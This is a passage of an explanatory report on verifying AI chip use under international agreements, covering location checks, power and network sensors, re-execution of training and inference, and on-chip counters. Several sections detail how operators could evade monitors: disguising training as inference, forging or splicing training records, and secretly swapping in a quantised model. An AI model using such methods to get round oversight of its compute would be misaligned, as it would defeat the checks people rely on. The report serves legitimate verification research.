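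By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill with minimal changes, and the last committee chairman they needed had consented. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, which they have done every year for half a century. If they pass it in December and the one-year limit remains, the requirement will apply by the end of 2027. That is about three years after Scher and Thiergart's report and in the middle of their range. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also describes about one year as enough for the checks it proposes.

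Even then, many chips would remain outside the system. The committee's text covers exports and transfers, so it apparently would not apply to chips that are already abroad and stay with their owners, or to chips that never leave the United States.

### Why a treaty needs more

Export officials can tolerate many failures because, according to Feldgoise, they aim to disrupt large smuggling rings. Preventing all smuggling would be impossible. A chip that stops responding gives investigators a lead, even if they never find out exactly where it went.

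A treaty partner who fears a secret training run needs to know about nearly all of the chips and which building each one is in. Knowing that a chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur is enough to show that nobody has taken it to China, but it is not precise enough for inspectors. IAPS expects that combining location checks with a registry would make large-scale deception impractical for most opponents other than states. A state could attack the keys and lay its own cables.

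Under Nvidia's scheme, an American company runs the servers that measure the delays, and the US government audits the results. China is very unlikely to accept this as proof of where American chips are. Its cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as a backdoor, which Nvidia denies. The scheme also does not cover Chinese-made chips. A mutual treaty would need landmark servers that both sides trust and a similar location function in chips from both countries.

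A chip can also be in the correct location but have the wrong user. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres instead of buying them, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains, and those chips would pass every location check.

### Chips that nobody declares

Registries, inspections and location checks all start from a list of known chips. Finding the chips missing from the list is the hardest part of the count.

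Smuggling into China shows how large the uncertainty is. US prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten schemes, which together give a minimum for the number of smuggled chips. One statistical estimate puts the total at over 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025 alone. Feldgoise compares the problem to an iceberg that could be 50 or 90 per cent under water, which would make the true total two or ten times what investigators have found. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power and possibly most of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion discovered so far was insignificant, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports. This is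 compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, because Nvidia referred only to what authorities and journalists had found.

Searching trade records does not close the gap. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes from July 2025 to January 2026. It identified 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. It counted only chips named in the documents, and buyers often include chips in large contracts for other equipment.

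A treaty would need a far more complete list than such records can provide. Suppose governments reconstruct a registry from factory and sales records that includes 98 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips. The missing 2 per cent would be about 400,000 chips, nearly as many as the estimate for two years of smuggling. The registry would have to be 99.975 per cent complete to miss no more than 5,000 chips, the number at one of Scher and Thiergart's smaller sites.

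New chips are easier to count than chips already sold, because inspectors could register each one as it leaves the factory. This requires access to every factory that can make them, including those in China, and a state could still run a secret production line. For chips already sold, inspectors would have to compare factory output with records of sales, repairs and scrapped machines, and treat any chips unaccounted for as possibly still in use.

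## Reading a data centre's activity with external sensors

Even a complete list of chips and their locations does not show what the chips are doing. A verifier could find out using the network taps and power sensors that Baker and colleagues propose. Inspectors could fit both to existing data centres, and neither relies on data reported by the chips themselves.

### What the sensors record

A power meter records how much electricity a chip, a rack or a whole building uses from moment to moment. Training leaves a regular pattern in this record because it repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, the chip runs data forward through the model, works backwards to find how each weight should change, then updates the weights. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so power briefly dips. Inference only runs data forward through the model.

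In a large training run, thousands of chips pause together about once a second to exchange results, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. When many chips go idle at once, a facility can drop from nearly full power towards an idle level of 20 to 25 per cent within seconds, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). During inference, power use follows requests from many users, which arrive at random. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres which found that only about 3 per cent of power capacity was spare during training, because the chips peak together, and about 21 per cent during inference.

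A network tap gives a far more detailed record, since it can capture the data itself as well as its amount and timing. But Scher and Thiergart note that links between chips inside a data centre often carry more than 400 gigabits per second. At that speed, one link carries over 4 million gigabytes a day. Storing all of it would be impractical, which is one reason some designs, such as that of Cankaya and colleagues, keep only hashes. The data can't be read from a hash, so the verifier has to rerun some of the declared work and compare the hashes. If the operator encrypts the traffic, a tap without the keys reveals little more than its amount and timing.

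### From a recording to a verdict

To build a classifier that tells training from inference, researchers record many jobs known to be one or the other and reduce each recording to a few dozen numbers, such as the signal's strength at different frequencies. A program then finds the combinations of these numbers that best separate training from inference.

Earlier work on data from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster, reached about 95 per cent accuracy, but the users had no reason to disguise what they were running. The 2026 experiments use newer chips and include disguised workloads.

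In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a recent data-centre chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier first separates AI from non-AI work, then training from inference. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models it had not been trained on. The probe took 10 million readings a second, but the results barely changed when they kept only one reading in 256, so a much cheaper instrument might be enough.

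They then disguised training as inference in four ways. In each test, they trained the classifier on three of the disguises and tested it on the other. It detected at least 99 per cent of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, for the hardest, which mixed small, brief updates into ordinary inference. Adding a rule to detect the dip during the update raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

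Software on the chip also reports power, temperature and similar measures, which are free to read. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), cited by Gargiulo and Kulp, reached about 98 per cent accuracy with these readings, but only 43 per cent against the disguise that was hardest to detect. The operator controls that software and could replay old readings. To fake an external probe's readings, the operator would have to change the work itself.

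A classifier that scores well in one experiment may do worse in the next. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to new recordings from the same type of chip. The version that had been trained on disguised workloads labelled every recording of a model reading prompts as training. The other version mislabelled only 2.4 per cent of these recordings, but missed the best-hidden training run completely. The two experiments used different sampling rates and filters, which may explain some of the errors. An inspector who brings a classifier into a foreign data centre would face the same problem, probably with different chips and software as well.

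Probes on individual chips also require a lot of access. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examined what one power meter on a whole facility could detect. They looked for the rise and fall in power, about once a second, that training produces. This rhythm drifts when chips overheat or one chip slows the rest, so a search for a fixed frequency soon loses it. They therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a drifting signal. A meter taking two readings a second was enough to detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings of inference.

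Extreme variation in the amount of work per step was the only one of eight disguises that defeated this method. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. However, all the power data came from a simulation, and the method would also flag other machinery with a similar rhythm.

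### Calibrating under supervision

Scher and Thiergart expected a state to fool an ordinary classifier fairly cheaply, perhaps by accepting training that is 20 per cent slower. Their remedy is to calibrate the sensors on the operator's own machines:

1. The operator runs its most common permitted work while inspectors read the code to confirm what it is.
2. The inspectors record the power draw, network traffic and other measures. These readings become the signature of that work.
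3. The inspectors then give up their access to the code and only compare new readings with the signature.
4. If the readings depart from the signature, or the operator changes its work substantially, they review the code again.

This makes cheating harder, because hidden training has to resemble one particular declared activity instead of merely looking unlike training. It also requires the operator to let inspectors see its code for a time, and the inspectors to be sure they are seeing the real code.

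Kimpson was the first to test this idea with an external sensor and an operator who tries to hide training. The permitted work, on one H200, was a small model reading prompts, generating text or sitting idle. A program trained only on recordings of this work raised an alarm when several five-second recordings in a short period looked different. Five kinds of disguised training looked different in at least 99.9 per cent of recordings. In a day of continuous monitoring, the program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

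The test also revealed two ways calibration can go wrong. If the inspectors forget to record a permitted activity, the alarm sounds almost constantly while that activity runs, so they soon notice. A contaminated calibration is more dangerous because it may give no warning. When training made up about 5 per cent of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting the best-hidden training run and raised no extra alarms. It still detected ordinary training, so testing it with that would not have exposed the fault. Inspectors therefore have to supervise the calibration closely, and later test the monitor with training that is about as hard to detect as the kind they fear.

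Signatures may also change with time. In a rough check, a signature recorded over about four minutes on one day triggered alarms on 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. Recording over several days largely solved this for text generation. But the experiment covered only one model, with 168 million parameters, and a company that serves dozens of models under changing demand would need a much larger set of signatures. Kimpson did not test how the work of recording them would grow.

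### When most alarms are false

A classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 workloads and one of them is a violation. A classifier with 95 per cent sensitivity will probably catch it. With 95 per cent specificity, the classifier will also wrongly flag 5 per cent of the 999 permitted workloads, or about 50, so only about one alarm in 50 will be real. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a program that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.9 per cent of these cases.

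Repeating the measurement helps if the errors are independent. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce the 50 false alarms to about 2.5 and still catch 90 per cent of violations. But an unusual permitted workload may look suspicious every time, in which case a second measurement adds little.

Longer observation could make the facility meter's alarms much more reliable. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute recording means about three false alarms a day at every site. When Kimpson and colleagues judged a whole day at once, they could catch 87 per cent of the best-disguised runs with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. If one day in 1,000 contained a violation, nearly half of the alarms would be real.

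Monitoring chips individually multiplies the number of false alarms. The monitor that Kimpson tested raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity. At the same rate, a site with 10,000 monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. A single alarm is weak evidence for any rate, and the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time, so the rate in a busy data centre could be different. Inspectors could respond only when many chips raise alarms together, which a large training run would probably cause, but that approach would need testing on more than one chip.

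An alarm from a calibrated monitor also shows only that the work was undeclared. The same monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time when the chip ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. The agreement would have to allow for visits to investigate alarms and for someone to pay for them.

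### Limiting the links between chips

A verifier can make training impractical, without having to recognise it, by limiting how fast groups of chips communicate. When a large model is trained, each group usually holds a copy of the model and works on different data. After every step, the groups exchange gradients, the proposed changes to all the weights. For a model with a trillion weights, the gradients take up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. A single exchange would take about 23 days over a link that carries 1 megabyte a second.

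Answering users' text requests (inference) takes far less bandwidth than training. Scher and Thiergart compared the two for Llama 3.1, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. Training it with groups of 128 chips requires each group to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second. If the same group does inference instead, the incoming text takes up at most about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less. A bandwidth limit between these figures would permit inference and block ordinary training.

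Inspectors could check such a limit without seeing any code. They would install special network equipment between the groups and watch it with cameras, and they might have to shield each group against hidden radio links. The equipment would also need a fast setting, because loading Llama 3.1 at the proposed limit would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing fast transfers about once every 48 hours. Inspectors would then have to make sure nobody uses these transfers to exchange training results.

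Low-communication training narrows the gap. Groups of chips train separately for many steps between combining their results, and they compress the data they send. In the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite, this worked about as well as ordinary training for a model with 150 million parameters, even when the groups combined results only once every 500 steps. A model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than with ordinary training when the groups combined results every 125 steps, and worse still at every 500. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, but that experiment did not fully account for the extra compute. Another method compressed the data 117-fold without harming fine-tuning.

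From these results they estimate that developers could exchange results 100 times less often and send 100 times less data each time, cutting the total data sent by a factor of 10,000. In the example with 2 terabytes, the average delay per step would fall from 23 days to 200 seconds. A step in Llama 3.1's training took about 6 seconds, so training would still be some 30 times slower. They propose a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, an eighth of the speed in the example, to slow Llama-sized training about a hundredfold even if developers use these methods.

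The 10,000-fold saving is a rough estimate, because it multiplies results from different experiments on much smaller models. It is also based on work from 2024 or earlier, and developers may have gone well beyond it since. A treaty would have to lower the limit as methods improve, but a limit much below 125 kilobytes a second would interfere with text. Compressing the text would allow a somewhat lower limit. Images and video need more bandwidth than text, so a strict limit would restrict some permitted services.

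Developers can also divide a model by layers, so that each group holds only part of it and passes on intermediate results. This needs much less communication than exchanging gradients. Scher and Thiergart calculate that, even with hundredfold compression, 128 groups under their limit could process only about 1,250 words or word fragments a second. Llama 3.1's training processed 2.6 million a second.

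A change in how developers use compute could weaken the method more. If most of the work of making a new model is generating its training text, that work is inference and stays below the limit. Low-communication training may also make the rhythm in the facility's power use harder to detect, since separate groups of chips no longer have to pause at the same time.

### The 2024 ranges and the prototypes since

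Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that sensors for power or network traffic would take 1 to 2 years. Another table in their report gives 1 to 3 years, probably because it allows for manufacturing time. They note there that the world had a few million high-performance AI chips and that making enough sensors for them could take many months or a couple of years. They estimated 1 to 2 years for limiting bandwidth with network equipment and under 2 years for calibrated signatures.

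Two years later, calibrated signatures have worked only as a prototype, on one chip in a laboratory. The estimate was for a method in use, but it assumed a government effort that has not taken place, so this result doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. A few researchers got this far with a clamp-on probe and a borrowed chip, which suggests that the basic measurement is not the main obstacle.

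The next prototypes cover whole racks. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published after July 2026, describes a pilot that puts network taps on a rack of H200s and is meant to check the rack's work by rerunning it. It was published by Amodo, the hardware engineering firm that hosted the H200 for both chip experiments. Amodo is also working on tap design, network traffic hashing and power analysis. It gives no completion date or results.

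The first remaining step for the taps is to make them fast enough to hash everything on a link of 400 gigabits a second or more. They can't miss any traffic, because an operator could hide work in the gaps. For the power sensors, Baker and colleagues ask for tamper-proof server enclosures and a way to predict the power draw of a declared workload. Calibration on the operator's machines might replace such predictions for routine work, but not for a new training run.

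Mass production has become a bigger task since 2024. The longer range was based on a few million chips, and Epoch AI recently counted 20.2 million, although the two counts may define the chips differently. If every chip needs its own sensor, the upper end of 3 years now looks more realistic than 1 or 2. Installing one meter per building would take far fewer devices. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and even several times that number would be a small order for a manufacturer. Facility meters could therefore be ready first if the simulated results can be reproduced in a real data centre.

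The hardest step to schedule is testing against deliberate disguise. In the experiments so far, the researchers chose the disguises themselves, and Kimpson left out the one that earlier classifiers had handled worst. A state would study the detector and adjust its disguise until the alarms stopped. It could also supply the extra compute. The most demanding disguise in these experiments used 267 per cent more, which makes the total less than four times that of undisguised training, far from the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want. The start-up Lucid Computing has begun more independent tests on racks of H100 chips. According to Amodo, a government-funded team of attackers controls the plan for these tests and publishes its results, including the failures.

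## Checking declared training and inference by running parts of it again

A power sensor can show that a chip is training a model, but not which model or on what data. A verifier can check a developer's declaration of these details by repeating part of the declared work and comparing the results. Jia and colleagues proposed this method in 2021, under the name proof-of-learning, so that a developer could prove it had trained a model, for example in an ownership dispute. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea to rules on large training runs, where the developer itself may lie.

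### The protocol

During training, a developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the model's weights at that moment. The work between two neighbouring checkpoints is a segment, which anyone with the starting checkpoint, the code and the right data can repeat. The check then goes as follows:

1. Before training, the developer fixes the code, the settings and the order of the training data, and gives the verifier a hash of each. After that, the developer can no longer change the originals unnoticed.
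2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and hands over their hashes too.
3. Once the verifier has the hashes, it picks segments at random.
4. The developer loads the code, the data and the two checkpoints for each chosen segment into a trusted cluster, where the verifier's software compares them with the hashes.
5. The cluster reruns the segment from the first checkpoint and compares the resulting weights with the second. Only the verdict leaves the cluster.

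If 1 per cent of the segments are false and a rerun always exposes a false one, 300 random checks give the verifier a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If a rerun exposes a false segment only half the time, the verifier needs about 600 checks for the same chance.

This takes much less compute than repeating the whole run. If a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has 10,000 segments, rerunning 300 of them takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each working at 40 per cent of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about nine days. If the run were split into 100,000 shorter segments, rerunning 300 would take less than one day, but the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, that means 200,000 terabytes instead of 20,000. Shavit expects such overheads to grow in proportion to the developer's total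 compute, and notes that developers would accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent.

### Forged records

A successful rerun shows that the declared work leads to the declared result, but it does not show that the developer did that work, because someone might construct a false record that passes. Baker and colleagues, drawing on a 2023 paper by Choi and colleagues, therefore want the verifier to test both whether the work leads to the result and whether the developer did the work.

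Random sampling is unlikely to catch splicing, in which a developer joins the records of two different runs and presents them as one. Every segment is genuine except the one at the join. If there are 10,000 segments, 300 random checks have a 3 per cent chance of including that segment. Baker and colleagues instead recommend running a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as looking for an abrupt jump in how much the weights change.

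A developer could claim that a trained model was the random starting point of a new run, or report one long run as several short ones. Shavit would prevent both by requiring the starting weights to be generated from a short seed by a known random-number generator. A developer could also arrange the training data so that it leads to weights prepared in advance. Putting the data in a verifiably random order defeats any attack that depends on a carefully chosen sequence. The verifier can also test whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data it was supposedly just trained on, since models memorize recent data best.

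Code declared as training might instead copy finished weights from a file labelled as data. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing only code with the structure of ordinary training, in which each update adds a simple function of the gradients to the old weights. The verifier can then recompute the gradients with its own program.

Reinforcement learning is harder to cover because the model generates much of its training data as it trains, so the developer cannot commit to that data beforehand. Baker and colleagues think it may be enough to check how the model generated the data, but nobody has shown that it is.

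Shavit defined a full solution, called a proof-of-training-transcript, as a procedure that accepts nearly all true records, runs efficiently, and makes a convincing forgery require more than some specified amount of computation. This is stricter than proof-of-learning because the cheater already has the true record to work from and may be willing to use more computation on the forgery than on the original run. Shavit left the problem open, and by then other researchers had found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed tests for forged code and data among the unsolved problems, and described the experiments on existing defences as limited.

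The developer must commit to its record without knowing which tests the verifier will apply, which gives the verifier an advantage. The verifier can keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, and this may deter a state from cheating even if no single test is reliable.

### Why honest reruns disagree

Rerunning even an honest developer's work may not give exactly the same result, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

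An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel. The order in which it adds them depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers gave the model Qwen3-235B the same input 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different outputs.

Each training update builds on the last, so small rounding errors make two runs of the same training gradually drift apart. The verifier therefore has to accept a rerun if its weights are close enough to the declared ones, and any tolerance wide enough to allow for this drift also allows small falsifications. These could accumulate because each rerun starts from the developer's own checkpoint. A developer who cheats could shift the weights by the full tolerance in the same direction in every segment, whereas rounding errors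 would partly cancel out. Shorter segments leave less time for drift, so the verifier can use a narrower tolerance.

It is better to remove the noise, which software can do by forcing a chip to add numbers in a fixed order. The results are then identical as long as the model, the software and the type of chip stay the same, so the verifier can demand an exact match. Baker and colleagues report that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, so this is possible even at large scale. They also identify six causes of variation in inference and a fairly simple remedy for each. One remedy is to calculate with whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order if the software handles overflow correctly.

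### Experiments on inference

Inference is easier to check than training because each answer is a separate piece of work. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a random-number generator that starts from a seed. A verifier who knows the seed can recreate the noise, recalculate the scores and see which token the software should have picked.

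Karvonen and colleagues built a test on this, called Token-DiFR, which measures how far each declared token scored below the verifier's own top choice. In honest runs, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched that choice exactly. The provider does no extra work. The verifier can process a finished answer all at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it, so checking one token in a thousand adds about 0.02 to 0.03 per cent to the total computation.

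Token-DiFR was tested on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. In one test, the provider secretly stored the weights in 4 bits each instead of 16. This matters for a treaty because a version of the declared model that needs less hardware would leave capacity free for hidden work. Token-DiFR separated this model's outputs from honest ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Detecting a subtler change, which stored only the model's working memory at lower precision, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. As with the power sensors, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would be too high for constant monitoring, so the verifier would need larger batches or a stricter threshold.

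A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs fewer tokens but more cooperation from the provider, which must record a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values while it generates the text. The verifier compares this with a fingerprint from its own rerun. Two tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit weights. TOPLOC, an earlier method, records the largest internal values instead and needs more data for the same accuracy.

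The same experiments show how much fidelity the verifier loses when its hardware differs from the provider's. This table shows how many bytes of fingerprint data per token each method needed to detect the lower-precision working memory almost perfectly in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the three models.

| Hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and verifier both use H200 chips | 0.28 | 0.56 |
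| Provider uses A100, verifier uses H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

With different chips, Activation-DiFR needed about 26 times as much data. The standard version of Token-DiFR could reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of the larger model's answers when the hardware matched, but not when the verifier had to tolerate both types of chip. Combining the token scores differently restored much of the lost sensitivity.

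Another weakness of fingerprints is that they show only that the declared model could have processed the text. A cheat could write any text by other means, run it through the model and submit perfect fingerprints. Token-DiFR mostly prevents this because the seed leaves little choice of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods together for critical applications. They have not tested either on speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

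*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* uses the small remaining freedom to measure how much data a cheat could smuggle out. All traffic passes through a device that records commitments to it, and the prover must show that randomly chosen outputs match what a permitted computation would predict. If 2 per cent of tokens may differ, each with three possible alternatives, an output can carry about 0.17 bits of hidden information per token. A data centre that produces a million tokens a second could then leak some 22 kilobytes a second. Hidden training could still take place, but at that rate the weights of a 2-terabyte model would take nearly three years to get out.

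All these methods require the provider to keep users' prompts and answers for a while. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add about 0.01 per cent to the cost of inference, so privacy is the greater concern. The provider could delete the data after a few days, or send the verifier only hashes and keep only the items the verifier selects.

### Adding up the compute

Reruns can confirm the declared work, but chips may also have done undeclared work. In compute accounting, the verifier adds up the confirmed work and compares the total with what the known chips did or could have done.

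Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the verifier's sensors indicate that the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The difference could come from a secret run half the size of the declared one, or from recomputation. When a chip works backwards through a model during training, it needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and calculating them again can be faster than fetching them from memory. Baker and colleagues distinguish model FLOP, which count each operation once, from hardware FLOP, which include the repeats. Both figures can be correct if the developer declared model FLOP.

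The verifier can check how much of the computation is recomputation by rerunning a segment of training and counting the operations. The forward pass is roughly a third of the work in a training step, so repeating all of it once adds about 33 per cent. A developer who attributes an extra 50 per cent to recomputation would have to show code that repeats more than one full forward pass. An agreement could also ban recomputation, but this would make training considerably less efficient.

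Operations are hard to infer from outside, as the experiments with power meters showed, so a verifier may prefer to count the hours for which chips were active and assume how efficiently they worked. Suppose each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second and does useful, unrepeated work at 50 per cent of that peak, which Baker and colleagues describe as common in training. The declared run should then take 5.6 million chip-hours. If the chips run at the same speed but recomputation adds 50 per cent more work, the run takes 8.3 million chip-hours, and an honest developer cannot account for 2.8 million of them. If the verifier allows for recomputation and accepts 8.3 million, a developer who avoids it can secretly use a third of those chip-hours for other work.

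A better estimate of the efficiency each workload can reach would narrow this gap. Baker and colleagues also suggest helping honest developers reach the assumed efficiency. But a cheating developer can also inflate the declared work, by claiming to have run the same job several times or by submitting code full of useless steps that the chips never performed. They consider the useless steps the hardest to counter. Some compute will therefore remain unexplained, and as algorithms improve, it could produce a more capable model every year. For this reason, they expect outside measurement to be most useful early in an agreement.

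### The trusted cluster

Shavit's protocol and most later versions need somewhere to rerun secret work. The developer must be sure that its model and data cannot leave, and the verifier that the machines give correct results. Baker and colleagues therefore have the verifier supply, guard and operate the chips, while the developer controls the space around them, where it can cut network connections, block radio signals and search people on their way out. The developer also limits how much information the verifier takes away. A pass or fail for each of 300 segments amounts to 300 bits, far too little to contain a model.

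Choosing the chips is harder. For an exact match, the cluster needs the same type of chip as the developer used, which may come from a company in the developer's own country. A hidden backdoor in such a chip could make forged segments appear to match. The verifier can have the developer convert its code to run on chips the verifier trusts, but different chips round differently, so the results will match only approximately. Using both types limits the risk, because a backdoored result would have to stay close to the trusted one to avoid detection. Simulating the suspect chip in software would be more precise, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues put the overhead at around 10,000-fold, which rules it out for all but tiny samples.

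*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper on equipment that states could quickly add to existing data centres, looks for a way round this problem. A draft is titled *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*. In its design, both sides need to trust only simple analog components that they can inspect. For everything else, they rely on physical monitoring and repeating and cross-checking calculations.

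Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct and reveal nothing else about it, could eventually replace the reruns. They are still much too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about half an hour for one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take 41 days.

Scher and Thiergart called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and listed it among the projects that states must start early. Their range of 1 to 6 years for a trusted data centre is one of their widest, probably because the time depends on what each side will accept. A thousand commercial chips in a jointly guarded building could be running within about a year. If either state insists on examining the chips for backdoors or making new ones under joint supervision, the project could take as long as developing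 a new secure chip. The data centre must also stay compatible with the developers' hardware as it changes, which Shavit expected could be quite difficult.

### What exists two years later

Scher and Thiergart estimated 1 to 5 years for partial re-execution and 1 to 3 years for training-transcript proofs. Some of the software for checking inference already exists. Karvonen and colleagues have released a version of Token-DiFR for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. Customers can use it to check companies that serve open models if they turn off random sampling in their requests. However, a dishonest company could run the correct model for those requests and a cheaper one for all others. To prevent this, companies would have to let customers set the random seed for ordinary requests. To check a secret model, the verifier would also need its weights, and therefore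 a trusted cluster.

A test for inference at treaty scale could plausibly be ready near the middle of the 1-to-5-year range, counted from the start of a serious effort, if the two sides can agree on the cluster. The main remaining technical work is to try the method on much larger models and against an opponent who adapts to it. In the published experiments, most deviations were simple errors or shortcuts.

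The range for training-transcript proofs looks too optimistic if "proof" is used in Shavit's strict sense. More money and staff can speed up building a cluster, but nobody knows whether there is an efficient test that resists every feasible forgery. A collection of imperfect tests, some secret, could be ready sooner. It would be most convincing for training on a fixed dataset and least convincing for reinforcement learning.

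## Measuring inside the chip or a sealed enclosure

Sensors outside a chip do not account for all of its work, and reruns check only the work that a developer declares. An instrument inside the chip, or in a sealed box with it, could count operations as they happen. Baker and colleagues think functions built into chips could eventually give the smallest margins of error. But the prover owns the hardware, keeps it in its own building and can take it apart.

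### Three ways to count operations

The cheapest design uses counters that already exist. Nvidia's H100 counts its floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. A regulator could read these figures or issue a licence that caps them. But Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and software reads them through the chip's firmware, so an owner who alters the firmware could report a false count. Even an accurate count would include recomputation. Ansari considers this design the weakest against a hostile owner and suggests it for domestic rules on cooperative companies.

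Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each works like a prepaid electricity meter:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero, and the part of the chip that it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator or a group of states.
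3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance. An old licence is useless because the number is different each time.
4. Every operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip again.

The verifier knows how many licences it has issued, which limits how much work the chip can have done, so it doesn't need to read a count from the chip. But a block might control an adder or a switch that routes data, so the verifier would have to convert the allowance into FLOP.

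A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. The bigger obstacles are fitting the blocks into a crowded layout and getting chip designers to cooperate. The blocks cannot be added to chips that already exist.

To use a chip without a licence, an owner would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. If each attempt had a 999 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of disabling 5,000 blocks in a row would be 0.7 per cent. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but a design flaw shared by all the blocks could let an owner disable them all at once. Someone who stole the authoriser's signing key would not need to attack the blocks.

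A FlexHEG relies on one larger processor, sealed in with the AI chip. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), this "guarantee processor" can read the data and instructions that pass in and out of the chip, encrypt them and sign statements about them. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how such processors could count the operations behind a model trained on many chips:

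1. Every chip restarts with an empty memory and a count of zero.
2. Each guarantee processor keeps a list of the operations done by its own chip and by every chip whose work has reached it.
3. When a chip sends data to another, its processor sends the list too.
4. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own list. For chips already listed, it keeps the higher count.

The list prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The list shows that 2,000 of B's total came from A, so the correct figure is 3,000. A list covering a million chips takes up only about 30 megabytes.

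A developer could still try to hide earlier work by saving a partly trained model and loading it again as new data. The processors would therefore accept large amounts of outside data only after an auditor had inspected it or after a delay. If every run stopped at 10²⁶ FLOP and its results could be loaded again only after three months, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take ten runs and at least 27 months of waiting.

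This method combines the chips' counts reliably, but it still needs a source for each chip's count. Petrie and Aarne suggest the chip's counters, the code sent to it or its power draw. The guarantee processor would then have the same weaknesses as those sources, unless it recomputed a random sample of the chip's results. For that, Petrie and Aarne would like a processor with about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell chip.

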